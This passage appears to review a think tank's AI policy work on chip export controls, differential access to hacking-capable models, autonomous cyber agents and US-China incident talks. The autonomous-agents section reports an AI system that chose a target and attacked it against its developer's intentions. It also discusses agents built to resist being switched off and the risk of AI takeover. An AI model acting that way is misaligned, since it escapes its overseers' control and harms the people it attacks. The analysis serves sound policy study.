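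Neither bill was law by 5 December 2026. The Chip Security Act cleared its House committee 42–0, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills. If the Chip Security Act is still one of them, it could soon become law, because Congress reliably passes the defence bill.

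The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had backed its own version 43–1 in April (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). The full House does not appear to have voted on it.

### Enforcement in late 2026

New powers would not help much if officials chose not to use them. According to an Axios report summarised by AI Policy Daily, President Trump approved action three times in 2026, most recently on 5 November, against companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China, but Lutnick had not carried it out. Lutnick reportedly warned that the measures would start a trade war. His department denied that the Treasury secretary had confronted him about the delay.

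Regulators also did not consistently verify where controlled exports to China ended up, according to a Commerce Department audit described in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026). BIS received 23% more funding for 2026 and planned to hire more agents. IAPS has long argued that BIS lacks money and information, but more of either would not fix the stalled crackdown, which is a political problem.

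### The dispute over export controls

IAPS mostly studies how to enforce export controls, but some critics doubt that the controls achieve their aims. Steinfeld (2025) argues that they hold back American chip designers and push China to develop its own technology, perhaps in directions that Washington can't control. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) makes a similar case against a related bill and recommends that the United States invest in clean energy and attract skilled engineers instead. China's government has called the latest American measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

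Many commentators also took the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that controls had failed. Grunewald and Fist reply that DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on Nvidia chips that it could buy legally until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that chip bans, not money, were the company's main problem. This is good evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers, but it doesn't settle whether the delay is worth the lost sales and a stronger Chinese chip industry later.

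Beijing's cool response to the H200 complicates the case against export controls. If China prefers its own chips even when it can buy American ones, relaxing the controls may no longer do much to slow its drive for self-sufficiency. Critics of the controls can answer that years of American restrictions caused that preference.

The smuggling estimates don't settle the argument either. If smuggling is near the low end of Epoch's range, the controls still keep a lot of computing power out of China. If it is near the high end, most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was smuggled, and the United States was bearing the costs of controls that China had largely evaded.

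## Frontier security and relations with China

IAPS's Frontier Security team studies who should be able to use dangerous AI models that American companies have already built, and how the US government should oversee them. Export controls can slow China's AI developers but don't address these models. Most of the team's recent work is about hacking. The International Strategy team studies what China is doing about AI safety and how the US and Chinese governments could discuss it.

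### Who should get a model that can hack

A model that finds flaws in software can help people fix them or exploit them. If its developer blocks everyone from using it to find flaws, defenders lose a useful tool, while attackers can turn to open models, which anyone can download, or steal a better one. In May 2025, IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* instead proposed differential access, giving defenders earlier or fuller use of AI with strong hacking abilities than others get. It offers developers three approaches, which get stricter as models become more dangerous.

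| Approach | Kind of model | Who gets it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Skills little better than those of open models | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Few |
| Manage access | Skills that criminals could misuse, such as showing how to exploit a flaw | Large software and security companies get nearly everything, smaller vetted users get part, and the public gets a filtered version | Identity checks, logging and monitoring |
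| Deny by default | Skills that would let a small group hack like a state | A few vetted defenders, or only the developer and governments | Strict vetting and constant monitoring |

A developer picks an approach by testing the model and then judging its possible users. For the testing, IAPS suggests a UK AI Security Institute scale that runs from 0 (no hacking skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer then considers how securely and competently each organisation would use the model, and how much harm would follow if attackers broke into that organisation.

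An attack on an electricity company, for example, could do enormous harm. But such a company often runs decades-old control equipment under strict rules and has few staff who understand AI, so a powerful model would be of little use to it. IAPS proposes giving early access to the security firms that protect these companies. The firms could build tools that list every device on a network and flag unsafe settings. Unsafe settings are a sensible target because they played a part in all five infrastructure attacks that IAPS reviewed, three of which needed no major software flaw. Before the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, the company had a remote login that did not require a second proof of identity.

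If a model matched the cyber capabilities of a well-resourced state, even the security firms might lose direct access to it. Its owner could still run simulated attacks on important networks and tell the operators about any flaws it found. IAPS admits that operators would have to let the owner into sensitive systems, and might fear that an intelligence agency would keep the flaws for its own use.

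### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking abilities. It instead gave the model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in widely used software. The programme's launch partners included 12 large technology companies, among them Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco.

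IAPS had proposed a very similar "rapid response force" a year earlier, made up of companies whose software everyone else depends on. It named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples. Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped write the 2025 report, point out in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that all three joined Glasswing. There is no evidence that Anthropic got the idea from IAPS, and any developer that wanted to fix the most widely used software first would have chosen many of the same partners.

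OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is open to more users, with different levels of access. In June, Anthropic also moved towards managed access with Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model.

IAPS thinks both companies do too little to help defenders use what they receive. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that federal agencies and infrastructure operators appear less involved than big technology companies. Mythos also costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the government to negotiate access for its agencies and for infrastructure operators, covering cheaper models as well as the best ones. They also want agencies to search the government's own software for flaws, since nobody else is responsible for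 fixing it.

### Objections to restricting access

Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that access restrictions can favour organisations that are already well protected, and that policymakers misunderstand how attackers and defenders work. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that managed access divides AI "haves and have-nots". They propose a publicly funded effort, modelled on the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, to build tools for hospitals, utilities and ports and send engineers to install them. One US health research programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, but Baloo's objection will remain strong until other sectors get similar help.

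Restricted models can also leak, because every partner and contractor with access gives thieves another way in. IAPS proposes vetting users and monitoring what they do, but logs of a security firm's work may contain its customers' secrets. The 2025 report suggests encryption methods that could let developers look for misuse without reading everything, but it does not claim that these methods are ready for this use.

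Rival models may soon make the restrictions pointless. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on hacking tests within weeks, and Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open models are about eight months behind the best closed ones. They argue that a head start is still valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. That is reasonable, but finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them. A software company has to test each patch, and a hospital can't keep shutting down its systems to install them.

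Limited access also makes a developer's claims hard to check. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos and found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them, which is what Glasswing's partners mainly need the model for.

### Autonomous cyber agents

The team also studies AI systems that could run whole hacking campaigns without people. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Ee, Rosen and colleagues define these as systems that match today's top criminal groups or state-backed hackers. Kraprayoon and Ee write in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* that such a system must at least be able to carry out an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least $1 million. Their example is the 2015 theft of millions of security clearance files from a US government agency.

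They argue that a shortage of skilled hackers limits cyberattacks. Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, partly because its skilled operators could not keep up the pace. AI agents would remove much of that limit, since an attacker could run many copies at once. As costs fell, criminals would gain abilities that only intelligence agencies have now. Small utilities and hospitals, which have been safe partly because few attackers had time for them, would become worthwhile targets.

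There are early signs of this. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about 30 targets and automated 80% to 90% of the work. Irregular, an AI security company, found that leading models' success rate on expert-level hacking tests rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to 60% by late autumn.

Ee and colleagues offered 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when fully autonomous agents might become feasible. They extended past trends, in which AI's hacking abilities doubled every eight months. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt have since cited a British government estimate that the doubling time is four months. At that pace, the wait would be about half as long, and the agents could arrive in 2027 or 2028. Both forecasts assume that success on tests carries over to real networks, where defenders respond to attacks.

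The paper also describes two less likely dangers. An attack could spread by accident to systems connected with nuclear weapons, and a rival might mistake it for the start of a war. Operators could also lose control of an agent, which would be hard to switch off because they had built it to survive attempts to stop it. According to the paper, early agents were unlikely to escape in this way. IAPS has since reported on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a complete attack against its developer's intentions. This makes loss of control a more practical concern, although a single attack is far easier than surviving for months without human help.

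Kraprayoon and Ee don't expect states to accept a ban on weapons this useful. They want governments to promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems, to apply existing norms that protect civilian infrastructure, and to require senior approval for risky operations. Rivals would struggle to verify promises about secret operations, so the proposals for better defence are probably more dependable.

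### *After Mythos* and the government's response

O'Brien, Rosen and Christopher Covino published *After Mythos* in May 2026, while the White House was deciding how to respond to the new models. President Trump issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June and a national security memorandum on 6 June. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare sees both as a turn towards caution by an administration that had previously placed relatively few restrictions on AI companies.

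The table compares the memo's ten recommendations with those measures. Its sources are Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* and Axios' *AI+ Government*. The agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department.

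| IAPS recommendation | Government measure in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Protect advanced models from theft and sabotage | Partnership between AI companies and security agencies, due by October |
| Track rivals' AI progress and link warning signs to responses | Not a main provision of the order |
| Automate the defence of federal networks and infrastructure | CISA to widen access to defensive tools, including frontier models |
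| Set aside computing power for safety and security research | Not a main provision of the order |
| Make ODNI the hub for information on AI risks | Treasury to lead a narrower clearinghouse for software flaws and patches |
| Test models that companies use internally | Voluntary early access for the government, for up to 30 days; internal models not expressly included |
| Give AI agents on federal networks identifiers | Not a main provision of the order |
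| Build up independent testing and accredit auditors | Secret tests of hacking ability, with no apparent role for outside evaluators |
| Create a reserve of cleared experts and an emergency council | More cybersecurity hiring, but no reserve |
| Give CAISI a basis in law and at least $84 million a year | Treasury, NSA and CISA to lead the testing |

It is unclear whether the agencies met all their deadlines, which ran from early July to October. Rosen and O'Brien say the order advances several of the memo's recommendations, and on access to defensive tools it clearly does. But the White House gave the leading roles to the Treasury and the NSA, whereas IAPS had wanted ODNI and CAISI to lead. The memo is unlikely to have been the main cause of the order. Companies with early access to Mythos had already warned that it could undermine critical infrastructure, according to *The Next Mythos Moments*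 (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026).

IAPS staff found gaps in the order. Researcher Theo Bearman pointed out that its threshold for special treatment is based only on hacking, so the government might overlook a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The government then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect disabled the models for every customer, the Carnegie Endowment reported in July. The episode exposed a risk in IAPS's approach, because a government that helps decide who gets a model can also cut off the defenders who depend on it.

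A later IAPS memo, *Scaling Securely*, addresses sudden jumps in capability that could outpace safeguards. It proposes a six-month agenda for the executive branch to strengthen oversight and expertise while keeping the American lead in AI. The June measures partly overlap with this agenda but predate the memo, and it is too early to judge the government's response to it.

### Models inside companies

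AI companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and never release some of them. An internal model could cause harm if someone stole it or if it acted against its developer's wishes, yet outsiders may not know it exists. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, IAPS proposes a single reporting standard that would satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. This would spare companies from writing three separate reports, but regulators would still depend on what the companies chose to tell them.

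Companies also use these models to speed up their own research. In *Differential Automation*, IAPS argues that they should devote enough of this automated work to safety and security to be effective. Otherwise, AI could improve faster than people can develop safeguards. *After Mythos* similarly proposes that companies voluntarily reserve some computing power for such research. A company in a close race would have a strong reason to reserve as little as possible.

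### China's safety association and the incident channel

Britain, the United States and Japan set up the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI. IAPS's International Strategy team looked for Chinese organisations that did similar work and had fairly close government ties. It later studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, which some of the country's leading AI thinkers built as China's own safety institute. IAPS called the association's creation a "pivotal moment" but expected it to face domestic obstacles and tensions with other countries.

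Foreign governments need to know whom to talk to in China, and the association is only part of the answer. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither side has a government body that combines the skill to test models with authority over national security and diplomacy.

IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular talks between the two governments. They would agree on definitions, exchange information about risks and domestic rules, set up a way to notify each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. The proposal draws partly on an agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. IAPS argues that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the agenda is narrow and both sides gain something.

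The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start talking about AI safeguards and planned a meeting for mid-September, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. They have also agreed to create a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. IAPS responded with a memo on how to get the mechanism working quickly, using a standard written form, a list of people to notify and examples of incidents that would qualify.

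Some Americans want more from the talks, including Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who favours agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, expects the talks to produce only a way to manage crises, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. IAPS's plan is closer to Triolo's view. It requires little of either side, so it is easier to agree on, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system. A government might also hide an incident that involved a secret military project.

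### Nine strategies and the threat of sabotage

In January 2026 the institute published *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, which rates nine broad strategies for surviving the arrival of very powerful AI. The paper focuses mainly on three dangers: AI systems seizing control, wars caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to take power. The ratings are necessarily subjective. No country has been through such a transition, so there is no record to check them against, and someone who fears war most could reasonably rank the strategies differently from someone who most fears an AI takeover.

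*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 memo by IAPS researcher Oscar Delaney, reviews the debate over "mutual assured AI malfunction", the idea that states could deter each other from racing to artificial superintelligence (ASI) by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. For this to work, a state would have to detect the rival project in time, be able to damage it, and convince the rival that it would do so. An accident at a data centre could look like sabotage, and a channel for states to discuss such incidents might help prevent retaliation.

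### Limiting China's chips while talking to Beijing

IAPS supports both restricting China's access to chips and talking to its government. *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips* recommends a ban on remote access to controlled chips, stronger measures against smuggling, fewer licences for H200 sales and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. One aim of IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) was to "deny advantages to adversaries".

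Export controls on chips could make some of the institute's other plans work better. Differential access helps defenders only until rivals catch up, and *After Mythos* puts China seven to eight months behind. If the controls lengthen that gap, defenders have more time to repair their systems. Talks with China would deal with accidents, which the controls can't prevent.

The same memo also shows how the two policies could clash. O'Brien and his co-authors want US intelligence agencies to watch for signs that rivals are nearing dangerous capabilities, and to link those signs to responses such as stronger export controls. The proposed dialogue would ask China to share information about AI risks and incidents. An honest account of a serious incident might reveal how advanced a Chinese model was, and China could expect the United States to respond with tighter controls. IAPS has suggested subjects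 for unofficial talks that are less likely to reveal sensitive information, but withholding details of an incident makes it harder for the other side to respond.

The conflict has not prevented all cooperation so far, since China agreed to the notification mechanism while the chip controls were in force. Talks about limits on AI development, which McGuire wants, would be much harder to keep separate from the argument over chips.
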